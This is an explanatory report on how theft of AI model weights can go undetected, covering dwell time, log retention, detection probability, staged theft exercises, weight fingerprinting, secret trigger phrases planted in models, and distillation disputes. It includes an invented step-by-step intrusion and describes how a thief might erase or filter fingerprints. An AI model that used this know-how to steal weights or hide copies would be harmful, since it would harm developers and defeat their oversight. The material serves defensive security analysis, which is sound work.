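# Undetected intrusions and the loss of security lessons at AI developers

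## How a breach teaches, and what dwell time measures

An undetected intrusion is a break-in to a computer system that the owner never discovers. Organizations that discover a break-in often improve their security by finding the weakness the intruder used, fixing it, and watching for a repeat. An organization that never discovers the break-in misses this chance to improve. This matters especially for companies that develop advanced AI models, because their most valuable asset is a set of files, which an intruder can copy without moving the originals.

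Those files hold the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. RAND (2024), an American research organization, singled out weights as the asset to protect because they embody nearly everything expensive about making a model, including the computing power, the training data and the refinements of method. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. A thief who has the weights avoids those expenses and, by RAND's account, needs only two more things. The first is computing power to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words) in 2024. The second is the model's architecture, the structure its designers fix before training, which the thief might be able to infer from the weights.

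### An invented intrusion, day by day

The following case is invented. On day 0 an intruder logs in to an AI developer's network with the password of a contractor who left months ago and whose account nobody closed. On day 3 he finds an engineer's access key on a shared drive. The key opens the storage where the company keeps the 1.2 terabytes of weights for its newest model. From day 9 to day 20 he copies 100 gigabytes a night to a rented server abroad. On day 21 he deletes his tools and does not come back. The company's engineers notice nothing. The model still runs, the files are all there, and no customer complains.

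The twelve nights of copying are the exfiltration. OpenSSF's *Exfiltration* (2025), a glossary entry that quotes an American government standard, defines the term as "unauthorized transfer of information from a system". "Transfer" is slightly misleading because it suggests that the information has moved, when the intruder has made a second copy.

On day 130 a government agency telephones the company. Its investigators have searched a server in an unrelated case and found files that carry the company's internal names. This is an external notification, meaning that the company learns of its own breach from an outsider. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2025 Report* (2025), the yearly survey of a security firm that investigates breaches for its clients, contrasts it with internal detection, where the victim's own alarms or staff detect the intrusion. Mandiant also treats a message from the attacker, such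 as a ransom note, as an external notification, but counts these messages separately from those sent by police forces, security firms and business partners.

The dwell time in this case is 130 days, the number of days between the intruder's first access and the victim's discovery of the intrusion. Mandiant counts the days an attacker "is present" before detection, which gives the same number if the intruder is still inside when someone finds him. Here he left on day 21, so a literal reading of Mandiant's wording would give 21 days, even though the intrusion went unnoticed for 130. Dwell time measures a delay, and only for intrusions that somebody eventually discovers, so this case would have no dwell time if the agency had never called. The share of intrusions that victims ever discover is a separate quantity, the detection probability.

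After the call, the company's investigators turn to the logs, the automatic records of who logged in, which files they opened and how much data left the network. Few organizations keep logs forever. The period they keep them for is called log retention, and Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives 90 days as the standard. On day 130, the company's oldest surviving record therefore dates from day 40, nineteen days after the intruder left, so the investigators have only the agency's call to go on. If the agency had called on day 60, they could have traced the whole intrusion back to the first login. If it had called on day 95, the logs from day 5 onwards would have shown the weights leaving the network, but not the use of the contractor's password or the search of the shared drive.

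Logs expire oldest first, so the evidence of how an intruder got in disappears before the evidence of what he took. An intrusion can outlast the logs by far more than in the invented case. In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026) cited intrusions that lasted nearly 400 days and concluded that 90-day retention leaves their victims "completely blind" to the first access and the full extent of the damage. Longer retention only partly solves this, because some intruders erase the logs on the machines they control. Mandiant therefore advises organizations to send logs to central storage immediately and to set an alarm for when a machine unexpectedly stops sending them.

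### From breach to lesson

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's guidance, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), describes what an organization should do before, during and after a breach. Its recommendations contain a chain of five steps, each using what the earlier ones produced. Somebody notices the intrusion, investigators establish its extent and then its root cause, engineers make the repair, and somebody tests it.

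Intrusions are hard to notice because a large network constantly generates odd events, many of them harmless. Nelson and colleagues advise organizations to use software to filter these events down to a number that people can read. Staff compare the remaining events with the organization's criteria and declare an incident when one meets them. The response plan starts only after that declaration. In the invented case, the nightly copying might well have appeared as one large transfer among many, but nobody declared an incident, so nobody investigated. An outside caller can alert an organization when its own monitoring does not, so Nelson and colleagues want organizations to keep a channel open for such reports and take them seriously. They also observe that the signs of an intrusion may grow more obvious as it proceeds, but by then the harm may be much larger.

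To establish the extent of an intrusion, investigators need a starting point, such as an account, a machine or a date. They then look for traces of the intruder on the systems he is known to have attacked and on others he might have reached. Nelson and colleagues call this one of the most challenging parts of the work. A superficial search can make the intrusion look smaller than it is, and the intruder may then carry on indefinitely on machines that nobody has checked. A company can therefore know about a breach but miss most of it. For example, it can discover that someone was inside its network and never establish that he copied the weights.

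The root cause is the weakness or mistake that let the intruder in. To find it, investigators have to trace events back to the first access, which requires identifying the first machine the intruder touched and having that machine's records. They also have to judge how far back to trace the causes. The intruder in the example came in with a contractor's password, but the repair has to address the company's habit of leaving old accounts open. This is presumably why Nelson and colleagues ask for "underlying or systemic" causes. Investigators often can't even establish how the intruder got in. Mandiant could not determine this for 34% of the intrusions it investigated in 2024, and it took the size of that share as a sign of possible gaps in its clients' logging and detection. These clients all knew they had a breach and had specialists working on it, so much of the lesson can be lost even after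 the victim notices the intrusion.

To make the repair, engineers need to know everything the intruder touched and which weakness he used. If the company closes the contractor's account but leaves the engineer's key valid, the thief may be able to use that key to return. Repair without a diagnosis is possible, but it is crude and expensive. Nelson and colleagues note that when a highly sophisticated intruder's methods are not fully known, the company may have to replace the hardware of every compromised system. Even then, someone has to know which systems were compromised. The repair also becomes more expensive and complex the longer an intruder stays unnoticed, according to the full edition of Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026).

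The last step is to test the repair. Nelson and colleagues want staff to check restored systems for remaining traces of the intruder, confirm that the repair is adequate before the systems go back into use, and monitor them afterwards. A stricter test would be to hire someone to retrace the intruder's route and see whether it still works. But the tester would need to know the route, and in the invented case the logs that recorded it are gone.

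An organization can learn from sources other than its own breaches, which limits how much it loses by missing one. The 2012 version of the same guidance showed incident response as a cycle, in which a review at the end of each incident fed into preparation for the next. At that time, most organizations recovered within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, and Nelson and colleagues recommend that lessons often be shared as soon as staff identify them. They also list audits, exercises and intelligence about attackers' methods as sources of improvement. An AI developer that has missed a theft may therefore still close the contractor's account after, say, a routine audit. But it lacks proof that someone has already broken in through that account, which would be the most pressing reason to look for such weaknesses.

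### What the victim sees

How soon the chain starts depends a good deal on what was taken, because some losses are much harder to overlook than others. Ransomware is among the hardest to overlook. The attackers encrypt the victim's files and demand money for the key, so they have to make contact to be paid, and a company that couldn't open its files would soon notice anyway. The attackers themselves told the victim in 44% of the ransomware cases that Mandiant investigated in 2025, compared with 14% across all its investigations. The victims' own staff discovered another 41% of the ransomware cases, and outsiders discovered the remaining 15%.

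A fraudulent transfer is harder to notice, but it lowers the balance, and a bookkeeper who compares the bank statement with the ledger will find the difference. That may take until the end of the month, or much longer if the thief also keeps the books, but the money stays missing, so anyone who checks carefully enough can still discover the loss.

Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the company in the example could take an inventory of its weights every morning and find every file present and unchanged. The only evidence is the side effects of the copying, such as an odd login, an unusual read from storage, or a stream of outgoing data. RAND pointed out that the weights of the most advanced models run to terabytes, which makes unauthorized copying easier to monitor or prevent. But the data crosses the network once, and after that the victim has only the logs, for as long as it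 keeps them.

Some thieves eventually reveal a theft to demand payment for keeping the data private, but they choose when to do so. In one 2025 campaign that Mandiant described, the extortion notes arrived a significant time after the theft. Many thieves send no note at all. Mandiant found evidence of data theft in 37% of its 2024 investigations, while extortion over stolen data, with or without ransomware, accounted for 17% of all cases. In about 20% of cases, then, Mandiant found evidence of data theft but recorded no extortion. These figures cover only intrusions that somebody discovered. A thief who wants to run a stolen model, or a government that wants to study one, gains nothing by telling its developer.

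### Unwilling and uninformed organizations

An organization may fail to improve after a breach because it is unwilling. Its managers know what happened but change nothing, perhaps because repairs cost too much or because they think a repeat is unlikely. A fine, a lawsuit or a new head of security might change their minds. Other organizations fail to improve because they are uninformed. Their managers would gladly repair the weakness, but as far as they can tell, their defences held. A penalty for ignoring known breaches has no effect on them, because they know of none. The dispute over undetected theft at AI developers concerns uninformed organizations.

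The two are sometimes hard to separate, because ignorance can be partly a choice. A company that deletes its logs after 90 days to save on storage has chosen how far back it can look, even if nobody there thought of it that way. Such a company might still reform thoroughly if it learned of a theft, and the disagreement is about whether it would ever find out.

The pessimistic position is that an AI developer will learn nothing from a theft of its weights that it never notices, however willing it is to reform. One reply is that the developer would find out about the theft later and learn from it then. The other is that the developer can catch the copying as it happens.

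## The argument that an unnoticed theft teaches nothing

Set out in steps, the pessimistic position runs as follows.

1. An intruder can copy a developer's model weights and leave the originals untouched, so nothing goes missing.
2. A spy who wants to run or study the model gains by keeping the theft secret.
3. He can use his copy in private, where no outsider need come across it.
4. The developer may therefore never find out about the theft.
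5. An organization can draw lessons from a theft only if it knows that the theft happened.
6. The developer may therefore learn nothing from the theft, however willing it is to reform.

Nobody seems to have published all six steps as one argument. The parts come from former officials, economists and a computer scientist, most of whom were discussing other subjects.

In Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024), Andrew Grotto, a former White House cyber official, compared stolen AI secrets with stolen chip designs. A thief who has chip designs still needs the resources to build the hardware, whereas AI is code that he can use quickly. He can also hide a model running on rented or state-owned computers more easily than a new chip factory. Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute, a policy research organization, told Axios that theft by insiders "is hard to catch" unless a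 company films its employees constantly or searches them whenever they leave the building.

Apart from fearing punishment, a spy may also keep a theft secret because he wants to come back for the next model. If the developer knew how he got in, it would close the route. Allied codebreakers in the Second World War hid the fact that they could read German Enigma messages for much the same reason.

Outsiders may notice nothing, though this is an inference. The agency in the invented case found the stolen files by luck while searching a server for another reason. Investigators would have no such chance if a government kept the weights on its own computers. A thief who sells access to the model takes a larger risk, because the developer might recognize its own work by a model fingerprint, a distinctive feature of the weights or answers.

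These claims establish only that a theft can stay hidden, not how likely it is to be detected. Most of the argument's practical force depends on that probability. The claim that lessons require a known loss is a different kind of claim and has more research behind it.

### What organizations do after a breach they know about

If organizations ignored the breaches they knew about, it would hardly matter that they missed others. The best evidence that they do respond comes from job advertisements. *Human Capital Acquisition in Response to Data Breaches* (Bana, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2022) matches breaches listed by the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse with a large database of online job postings. It compares the change in hiring at firms that had announced a breach with the change over the same period at firms that had not. This difference-in-differences design removes trends that affect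 every firm, such as a general rise in demand for security staff.

Bana and colleagues found that firms became two percentage points more likely to advertise a cybersecurity job after a breach, and that the effect was strongest three months after the announcement. They found no such effect for breaches of paper records, which suggests the firms were responding to a weakness in their computers and not just to embarrassment.

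Some of the improvement, however, comes from public pressure. The same firms became about two percentage points more likely to advertise for lawyers and public relations staff, who deal with the aftermath of a breach rather than its cause. When news coverage and internet searches about a breach rose sharply, firms shifted their hiring towards security. A developer that discovered a theft and told nobody would feel less of this pressure.

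These firms advertised for information security analysts and for people to run their databases and networks, but not for network architects. Bana and colleagues take this to mean that firms respond mostly by getting better at detecting and analysing threats, and less by preventing them. If so, discovering one breach makes a firm more likely to discover the next, while a firm that discovers none has less reason to pay for detection, and its chance of detecting a breach may stay low for years.

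A study of this kind can't show what an undiscovered breach does to a firm, because the firm appears in the data as one that was never breached. Bana and colleagues would have counted it in the comparison group. They also measured job advertisements, which show that a firm intended to hire but not whether the new staff made it safer.

Spending by local governments follows a similar pattern. *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity*, a 2024 paper on the costs of cyberattacks, summarizes work by Jensen and Paine, who combined data on American municipalities' technology budgets, ransomware attacks and bond prices. It reports that the interest investors demanded on a municipality's bonds did not change within 30 days of an attack, but gradually fell over the next 24 months as the municipality's technology spending rose. Jensen and Paine argue that the extra spending made the municipalities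 less risky to lend to. Ransomware is a favourable case for learning because the attackers announce themselves. Two years is also a long time for a repair to take effect at an AI developer, which may release several models in that period.

### Why the absence of a known theft is weak evidence

A developer's failure to discover any theft may not mean that its defences work. *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016), by the Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley, starts from the observation that people can see a system is insecure when somebody breaks into it, but can never see that it is secure.

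Herley's running example is a password, which is good if it will protect an account from now on and bad otherwise. If a thief guesses it and empties the account, it was bad, but if nothing happens, the owner can't conclude that it was good, because a thief may guess it tomorrow. Herley himself had used a six-letter lowercase password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident. Such a password breaks most of the usual advice, but his experience doesn't prove the advice wrong.

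He concludes from this that observation can refute the claim that a measure is sufficient for security, but not the claim that it is necessary. A measure is sufficient if whoever adopts it is safe, so a single successful attack on someone who has adopted it refutes the claim. A measure is necessary if nobody is safe without it. Refuting that would require finding a secure system that lacks the measure, and no observation can establish that a system is secure. Defenders therefore get evidence that their measures are too few but never that they are too many. They keep adding measures, and they can't rank the ones they have by importance.

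The more modest claim that a measure improves security without being necessary is also hard to disprove. Even if firms with the measure suffer as many attacks as firms without it, the measure may still be useful. It may be a second line of defence that has not yet been needed, attackers may have found an easier route for now, or the attack may be so rare that a difference would take years to appear. Herley proposes stating in advance the conditions under which the measure should make a visible difference, so that the lack of one counts against it.

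Herley assumes throughout the paper that defenders recognize a bad outcome when it occurs. He remarks in passing that if they do not, "all statements about outcomes are unfalsifiable". He does not discuss silent theft, but it is such a case. A developer might believe that its access controls are sufficient, and a theft would refute that belief if the developer noticed it. Otherwise the developer keeps the belief and loses the only kind of correction that Herley's asymmetry leaves to defenders.

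The psychologist Robin Hogarth studied a related problem, which is why experience doesn't always make people better at what they do. As Walton (2024) summarizes the idea in *Kind and Wicked*, a "kind" learning environment has clear rules and immediate, accurate feedback, while a "wicked" one has unclear rules and delayed or uncertain feedback. *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015), an account of Hogarth's work on the education blog Learning Spy, describes wicked domains more strongly, as those where feedback is absent or biased.

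Hogarth's example of a kind domain is weather forecasting. A meteorologist who predicts rain for tomorrow finds out the next day whether she was right. Suppose instead that she works in a room without windows and learns of rain only when a colleague walks in wet, which happens on one rainy day in five. She would come to think that her forecasts of dry weather were almost always right. If her colleagues also stayed home during storms, she would believe that the rain in her town is always light. A developer that watches for thieves can suffer from both missing feedback, as in the first case, and misleading feedback, as in the second.

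Walton counts computer science among the kind environments because a programmer who makes a coding mistake gets an error message almost at once. Engineers at an AI developer may be used to such quick feedback in their work, but they get no error message when someone copies a file he had permission to read.

### What a quiet year is worth

A developer's chance of detecting a theft determines how much it can infer from a year without a known one. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the chance of a theft in any year is 10% and the developer would discover one theft in five.

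Imagine 1,000 such years, with a theft in 100 of them. The developer discovers 20 of those thefts and misses 80, so it has 980 quiet years, 80 of which contained a theft. A quiet year therefore lowers the developer's estimate of the chance of a theft that year only slightly, from 10% to 8.2% (80 in 980). If the developer discovered nine thefts in ten, it would miss only 10 and have 910 quiet years, and a quiet year would lower the estimate to 1.1% (10 in 910).

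In general, if *p* is the yearly chance of a theft and *d* is the chance of detecting it, the chance that a theft occurred in a year when none was detected is *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*). When *d* is zero, this equals *p*, because a developer that can't detect thefts learns nothing from not detecting any. The chance of detecting a theft in a given year is *pd*, so the expected wait for the first detection is 1/(*pd*) years.

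| With a 10% yearly chance of theft | 20% detection | 90% detection |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a quiet year contained a theft | 8.2% | 1.1% |
| Chance that ten quiet years contained at least one | 57% | 10% |
| Expected wait for the first known theft | 50 years | about 11 years |
| Average number of missed thefts before the first known one | 4 | 0.1 |

All of these figures assume that at most one theft happens each year, that one year's outcome does not affect the next, and that the developer discovers a theft in the year it happens or never. Later discoveries would improve the figures, which is why the reply that thefts eventually come to light matters so much.

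Even the eleven years in the better column is longer than most AI developers have existed, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to learn from thefts alone. A developer that detects 20% of thefts loses its weights four times, on average, before the first theft it can investigate.

Besides knowing whether a theft occurred last year, a developer wants to know whether its defences are good. Suppose it thinks they are equally likely to be good, with a 2% yearly chance of theft, or poor, with a 20% chance. If it discovers nine in ten thefts, then ten years without discovering one should raise its confidence that its defences are good from 50% to 86%. If it discovers only one in five, its confidence should rise only to 59%.

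In practice the developer does not know its detection probability either. A developer with a 2% annual chance of theft and a 90% chance of detecting it can expect a known theft in 1.8% of years, and so can one with a 20% annual chance of theft and a 9% chance of detecting it. The second is ten times as likely to lose its weights, but nobody could tell the two apart from their records of known thefts.

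Outsiders learn even less from a quiet year, because they hear only of thefts that a developer has discovered and someone has made public. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. If developers discover one theft in five and half of those become public, an outsider has a 10% chance of hearing about any given theft. A year without reports would then lower his estimate of the chance that a theft occurred from 10% to 9.1%. The public record would look much the same whether there had been no thefts or a few.

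### The attackers whom nobody catches

Some thieves are harder to notice than others, which the calculation so far leaves out. A developer that catches some thieves may draw the wrong lesson from them.

Suppose that 100 intruders break into a group of companies in one year. Sixty are criminals who work fast and carelessly, and the companies catch half of them. Forty are spies who work slowly, and the companies catch one in twenty. They therefore catch 30 criminals and two spies. Criminals make up 94% of the intruders in the companies' records, although their true share is 60%. Of the 68 intruders who get away, 38 are spies.

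A security chief who spends in proportion to those records will spend almost everything on criminals. If the spending works and the companies catch 80% of criminals the following year, they will catch 48 criminals and still only two spies. Their total will have risen from 32 to 50, which looks like a great improvement and might earn the security chief a larger budget, but spies will be as safe as before. An alarm designed for spies would have rung at most four times in those two years, and an accountant might reasonably question whether it was needed.

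Hogarth's work also describes this error. *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety* (Brooker, 2019), an engineer's essay, applies the idea to the design of large computer systems. It quotes a paper that distinguishes the setting where people acquire information from the setting where they apply it. Their conclusions go wrong when the two settings do not match. A developer learns from the intruders it catches and applies what it learns to all intruders, including those it misses.

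The opposite mistake is to treat every caught spy as proof that a larger number remain uncaught. In October 2026 prosecutors charged an OpenAI employee with trying to secretly record a conference room, an allegation his lawyer called out of character. Randy Watt, whose firm sells security assessments to companies, said in Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies* that "catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there". Taken literally, that is a detection probability of one in seven. Watt gave no data for this, and such data would be hard to get because it requires counting spies who haven't been caught.

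Jacob Coxon made a bolder estimate in a podcast interview, where he said he was 90% confident that China has spies inside OpenAI and Anthropic. He worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he left in September 2026 with a public warning that both companies were behaving irresponsibly. According to Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de OpenAI y Anthropic dijo estar "90% seguro"* (2026), he explained that people at the companies talk about the matter, sometimes as a joke, and that the companies do not check employees' backgrounds. He named nobody, said he did not want a witch hunt, and acknowledged that he is not a specialist in security procedures.

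Coxon's estimate is an opinion, though he had spent three years training models at these companies. UDN's *Anthropic前研究員警告：中國在美國兩大AI巨頭安插間諜*, a Taiwanese report that relays the *South China Morning Post*, notes that he offered no evidence. It also quotes Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, who called the claim very irresponsible. Talk among colleagues is poor evidence, since the people talking would not know who the spies were. If Coxon is right that vetting is weak, a spy could get in more easily, but that does not establish that one has.

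NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI* presents Coxon's warning as one about covert theft of models at any time, but a spy on the staff need not have access to the weights, let alone a way to steal them. His estimate also has the same defect as a developer's confidence in its clean record. Catching a spy would prove Coxon right, but if a company searched for a year and caught none, he could answer that the spies were good at hiding, and no search could show otherwise.

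### What a developer can learn without a known theft

A developer cannot look for the root cause of a theft it does not know about, so it is hard to deny that the developer learns nothing from that theft. But this narrow claim is close to being true by definition. A developer has more reason to worry about the broader claim that its defences will stay as weak as they were. That claim holds only if the thefts a developer knows it has suffered are its only source of lessons.

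Organizations do take precautions before they lose anything. According to Mint, OpenAI had been warning its employees about spies before the arrest over the recording device. Its trainers told them to wipe whiteboards after meetings in case someone had recruited the cleaners, and to be wary of strangers who ask about their work at the playground. The trainers also described how a foreign service sent one attractive visitor after another to an American diplomat's hotel room in Russia, a story OpenAI could use even though the target was someone else.

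Such precautions may even work better than repairs. Bana and colleagues cite a study by Kwon and Johnson, which found that security investments made in advance reduced failures more, and more cost-effectively, than those made after a breach. They also cite evidence that most security investment still comes after a breach. A known loss therefore seems to be the usual reason for improving security, but not a necessary one.

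The law can also give organizations a reason to improve security. Governments in the United States and Europe require organizations to disclose certain data breaches. *The GDPR's Rules on Data Breaches* (2024), an analysis of the European rules, cites American research suggesting that organizations paid more attention to security after such a law came into force. The threat of bad publicity apparently affected even firms that had no breach to report. That threat would have less effect on a developer that expects never to discover a theft, since it can't be punished under a disclosure law for hiding a theft it doesn't know about.

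Herley observes that new security measures can win acceptance because somebody has merely imagined an attack. This partly answers the pessimist, since defences can grow without any known loss. But his work also suggests that a developer relying on precautions alone has no good way to tell which measures matter. It does not know whether any cleaner has ever photographed a whiteboard, or whether the hours its staff spend securing whiteboards would be better spent controlling access to the weights. Somebody who had traced a real theft could tell it where to start.

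Other companies' breaches provide some of that guidance. AI developers use similar equipment and recruit from the same small pool of people, so the route into one company is often worth checking at another. But the known breaches at other companies, too, tend to involve intruders who were easier to notice. There is also no confirmed public case of weight theft, so developers have to reason from thefts of other things, such as documents or email.

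Failed attempts are more useful because they happen on the developer's own network. Suppose that thieves fail four times for every success, and that the developer notices one attempt in five whether or not it succeeds. If the chance of a successful theft is 10% a year, the developer faces an attempt every two years on average. It can expect to notice its first attempt after about ten years, compared with about fifty years if it could learn only from successful thefts. Failed attempts are probably clumsier than successful ones, so the developer would probably notice one sooner, but it would learn mostly about less skilled thieves.

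A developer can learn fastest by staging thefts itself. It hires a team to copy a large decoy file out of the storage where it keeps the weights, tells nobody on the security staff, and waits to see whether they notice. Because the managers know the theft took place, they get the feedback that a real thief would withhold. They also meet Herley's condition, since they have said beforehand when an alarm should sound. If the staff notice four of twenty staged thefts, the developer has a rough estimate of its detection probability, 20%, and a list of sixteen routes to close. At one real theft every ten years, it would take 200 years to experience twenty.

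The estimate holds only for thieves who work the way the hired team does. A team that copies everything in one night is easier to notice than a foreign intelligence service that spreads the copying over three months, or an employee who already has permission to read the files. Staged thefts can therefore repeat the bias towards careless intruders, unless the developer pays for a team to work as patiently as the spies it is worried about.

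## The reply that a theft would come to light later

A developer that fails to notice a model being copied may still find out later. A stolen model is worth little unless somebody uses it, which takes computers, staff and usually a product. Any one of these might expose the thief. If the chance of exposure were 10% a year, a theft would have a 59% chance of staying hidden for five years and a 35% chance of staying hidden for ten. On this view, the pessimist is wrong to treat the lesson as lost, because it is only delayed.

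A theft could come to light if somebody publishes the weights, a rival sells a service built on them, a government agency warns the developer, or a defector or a prosecution reveals it. Publishing the weights or selling such a service requires the thief to give outsiders some access to the copy.

### Weights that turn up in public

Developers have found out quickly when someone published their model's weights without permission. In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and sent the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The files were labeled with the model's name, and hobbyists and journalists were soon discussing them, so Meta could learn of the leak without a security alert.

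The second case took slightly more work to trace. In late January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded an unexplained model called Miqu to Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Users noticed that it resembled models from Mistral, a French developer. Within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that it was one of the company's old models. He blamed an over-enthusiastic employee of an early-access customer and said that the copy carried a watermark. A developer that gives each customer a differently marked copy can work out whose copy leaked.

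Neither case is strong evidence of how soon a silent theft would be discovered. Meta and Mistral had both given copies to outsiders, so the leakers didn't need to break into the developers' networks. The delay of a few days is also counted from publication, and nobody outside knows how long the leakers had already held the files. Most importantly, these leaks are known because the leakers published the files. A list of such cases leaves out thieves who publish nothing, so it will always make discovery look quick.

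Few serious thieves would have a reason to publish stolen weights. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, which he describes as a hasty blog post, Banerjee suggests that hackers who believe in open software might. He thinks a state is unlikely to publish them, because it would face diplomatic consequences once the theft was known. He also doubts that a state could make money by selling access to the model, because the original developer has more computing power and could undercut it.

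### Reading a fingerprint from the weights

Even if a thief publishes his copy under a new name, or the police find it on a server, the developer still has to show that the file comes from its own model. Comparing the two files number by number would fail after a trivial change, so researchers have developed fingerprints that survive alteration.

*Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (2025) defines the task as determining, from the weights of two models alone, whether those weights are related. The thief may have changed the copy a good deal by fine-tuning it (training it further for particular tasks), continuing its general training on trillions of tokens, pruning it (removing parts), or enlarging it and training the result.

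In a typical test, the developer takes one of its model's matrices, the large tables of numbers that make up the model's layers. It computes a short summary of the matrix that does not depend on how the rows and columns are arranged. It then computes the same summary for the suspect model and measures the distance between the two summaries. If the distance is below a threshold, the developer treats the models as related. Researchers set the threshold using pairs of models whose relationship they already know.

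Many tests use singular values as the summary. These measure how strongly a matrix stretches its input in different directions. A matrix with the rows (3, 0) and (0, 1) has the singular values 3 and 1. If a thief swaps the rows, all four entries change, but the singular values are still 3 and 1. He can shuffle a real model this way without affecting its answers if he makes the matching change in the next layer. *Ghost in the Transformer* (2025) tests a fingerprint of this kind against random shuffling, pruning, enlargement and merging with other models.

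The published results are good. *SELF* (2025) compares Llama2-7B, a later Meta model, with six fine-tuned versions of it. All six distances were below 13, against a threshold of 24, while two older measures missed some of the six. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) tests a method for telling descendants of a model from unrelated models and from models that had only learned from its answers. On its benchmarks, which used GPT-2 and a simpler network, every descendant scored higher than every other model. Attempts to disguise a copy without changing its behaviour did not change the score.

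Thakur and Khoury also classified ten public models correctly, three of them related to LLaMA-2 and seven not. This is encouraging, but seven correct rejections are consistent with a false alarm rate as high as 35%, so confidence in the test must rest mostly on the benchmarks. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is tiny by current standards. The test also requires models of compatible structure. *FNF* (2026) describes "weight repackaging", in which someone copies a model, adds layers or widens existing ones, and trains the result further. Most earlier methods compare models of the same size and design, so *FNF* proposes one that works across sizes.

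A fingerprint may establish that two models are related without showing which came first, and a rival could claim that the developer had copied the rival's model. *Witness Overlap* (2026) offers a way to tell, using a third model from the same family. If the parent model were a point on a map, one child model might lie three miles east of it and another, trained separately, four miles north. From the parent, the directions to the two children are at a right angle, so they are unrelated. From the eastern child, the parent is due west and the other child is to the north-west, so the directions partly overlap. This overlap shows which point is the child. A developer would usually have dated training records to settle such a dispute, but the method could help an outsider who has only the model files.

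### Asking a suspect model questions

If a rival sells access to a model and keeps the weights private, the developer can't check them for a fingerprint. But it can buy access and ask the model questions. Banerjee suggests that the developer train its model to react to a secret phrase. Years later, it could type the phrase into the rival's service and see whether the model reacts.

In *DNF* (2026), the developer fingerprints its model before release by fine-tuning it on examples that pair a trigger with the fixed reply "I AM A LIVE". The triggers use unusual styles, such as conversations rewritten in Shakespearean prose, so ordinary customers are unlikely to set one off. To test a suspect model, the developer sends it the triggers and measures the share that produce the fixed reply, called the fingerprint success rate. *KinGuard* (2026) uses a less conspicuous method. The developer teaches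 its model a body of connected information, then gives the suspect the opening of a passage and checks how closely its continuation matches.

The thief will probably train his copy further, which might erase the trigger. *KinGuard* reports success rates of 69%, 98% and 100% after fine-tuning on three different public datasets. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) fine-tuned ten marked versions of each of several models for three passes through a dataset. Nearly all the versions with 3 billion or 7 billion weights kept their fingerprints, but a few versions of the smallest models, with half a billion weights, lost theirs. A state with a large computing centre could train a copy for much longer and aim the training at removing odd replies.

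False alarms are less of a problem with secret phrases than with most tests. Suppose an unrelated model would give the planted reply to one phrase in a thousand. If the developer tries ten phrases and gets the planted reply every time, coincidence is not a serious explanation. The greater danger is that a developer invents evidence by searching a rival's model for odd replies and then claiming to have planted them. A developer can rule this out by depositing its phrases in a sealed record with a third party before it releases its own model.

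A planted fingerprint also has to be in the weights before the thief takes them, and it stays secret only if he does not steal the list of phrases along with the model. Even without the list, he can put a filter in front of his service that blocks strange questions and replies.

### Resemblance without a stolen file

Developers may also suspect theft because a rival's model behaves like theirs, but the resemblance may come from distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs. Distillation passes on some of the original model's abilities, and often its habits, without copying the weights.

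The Chinese developer Moonshot AI introduced its model Kimi K3 in July 2026. According to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*, a screenshot soon spread of K3 introducing itself as Claude, Anthropic's model. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, then analysed K3's answers and found that it called itself Claude in a significant share of them. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model, but Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers saw no evidence for this. A model could also pick up the name Claude from web pages that quote Claude's answers.

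Distillation can make a close resemblance between models weak evidence of theft, as an invented example shows. Suppose that among 1,000 rival models, 20 come from stolen weights, 600 come from distillation, and 380 are unrelated to the original. If 90% of the stolen models, 60% of the distilled ones and 2% of the rest closely resemble the original, then about 386 models do, and only 18 of those, less than 5%, come from theft. If the 600 distilled models were instead unrelated to the original, the figure would be nearly half.

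American security agencies believe distillation is very common. On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies call this the core of the firms' development strategy and say it happened "likely with Chinese government awareness". The firms allegedly shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers and sent questions through middlemen to hide their origin.

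The dates in the agencies' account do not all fit together. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and the agencies themselves say R1 came out in early 2025. DeepSeek updated V3 later, which may explain part of the discrepancy. The error, if it is one, does not refute the main allegation, but it is a reason not to rely on the list for which models were copied and when.

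China rejected the allegations the next day. Its commerce ministry called them "baseless and without legal basis", according to the translation in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry described distillation as a neutral method that companies everywhere use, and accused Washington of double standards, saying American developers have distilled Chinese models too. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately answer AP's questions, according to its article *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*. Moonshot declined to comment to AFP, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*.

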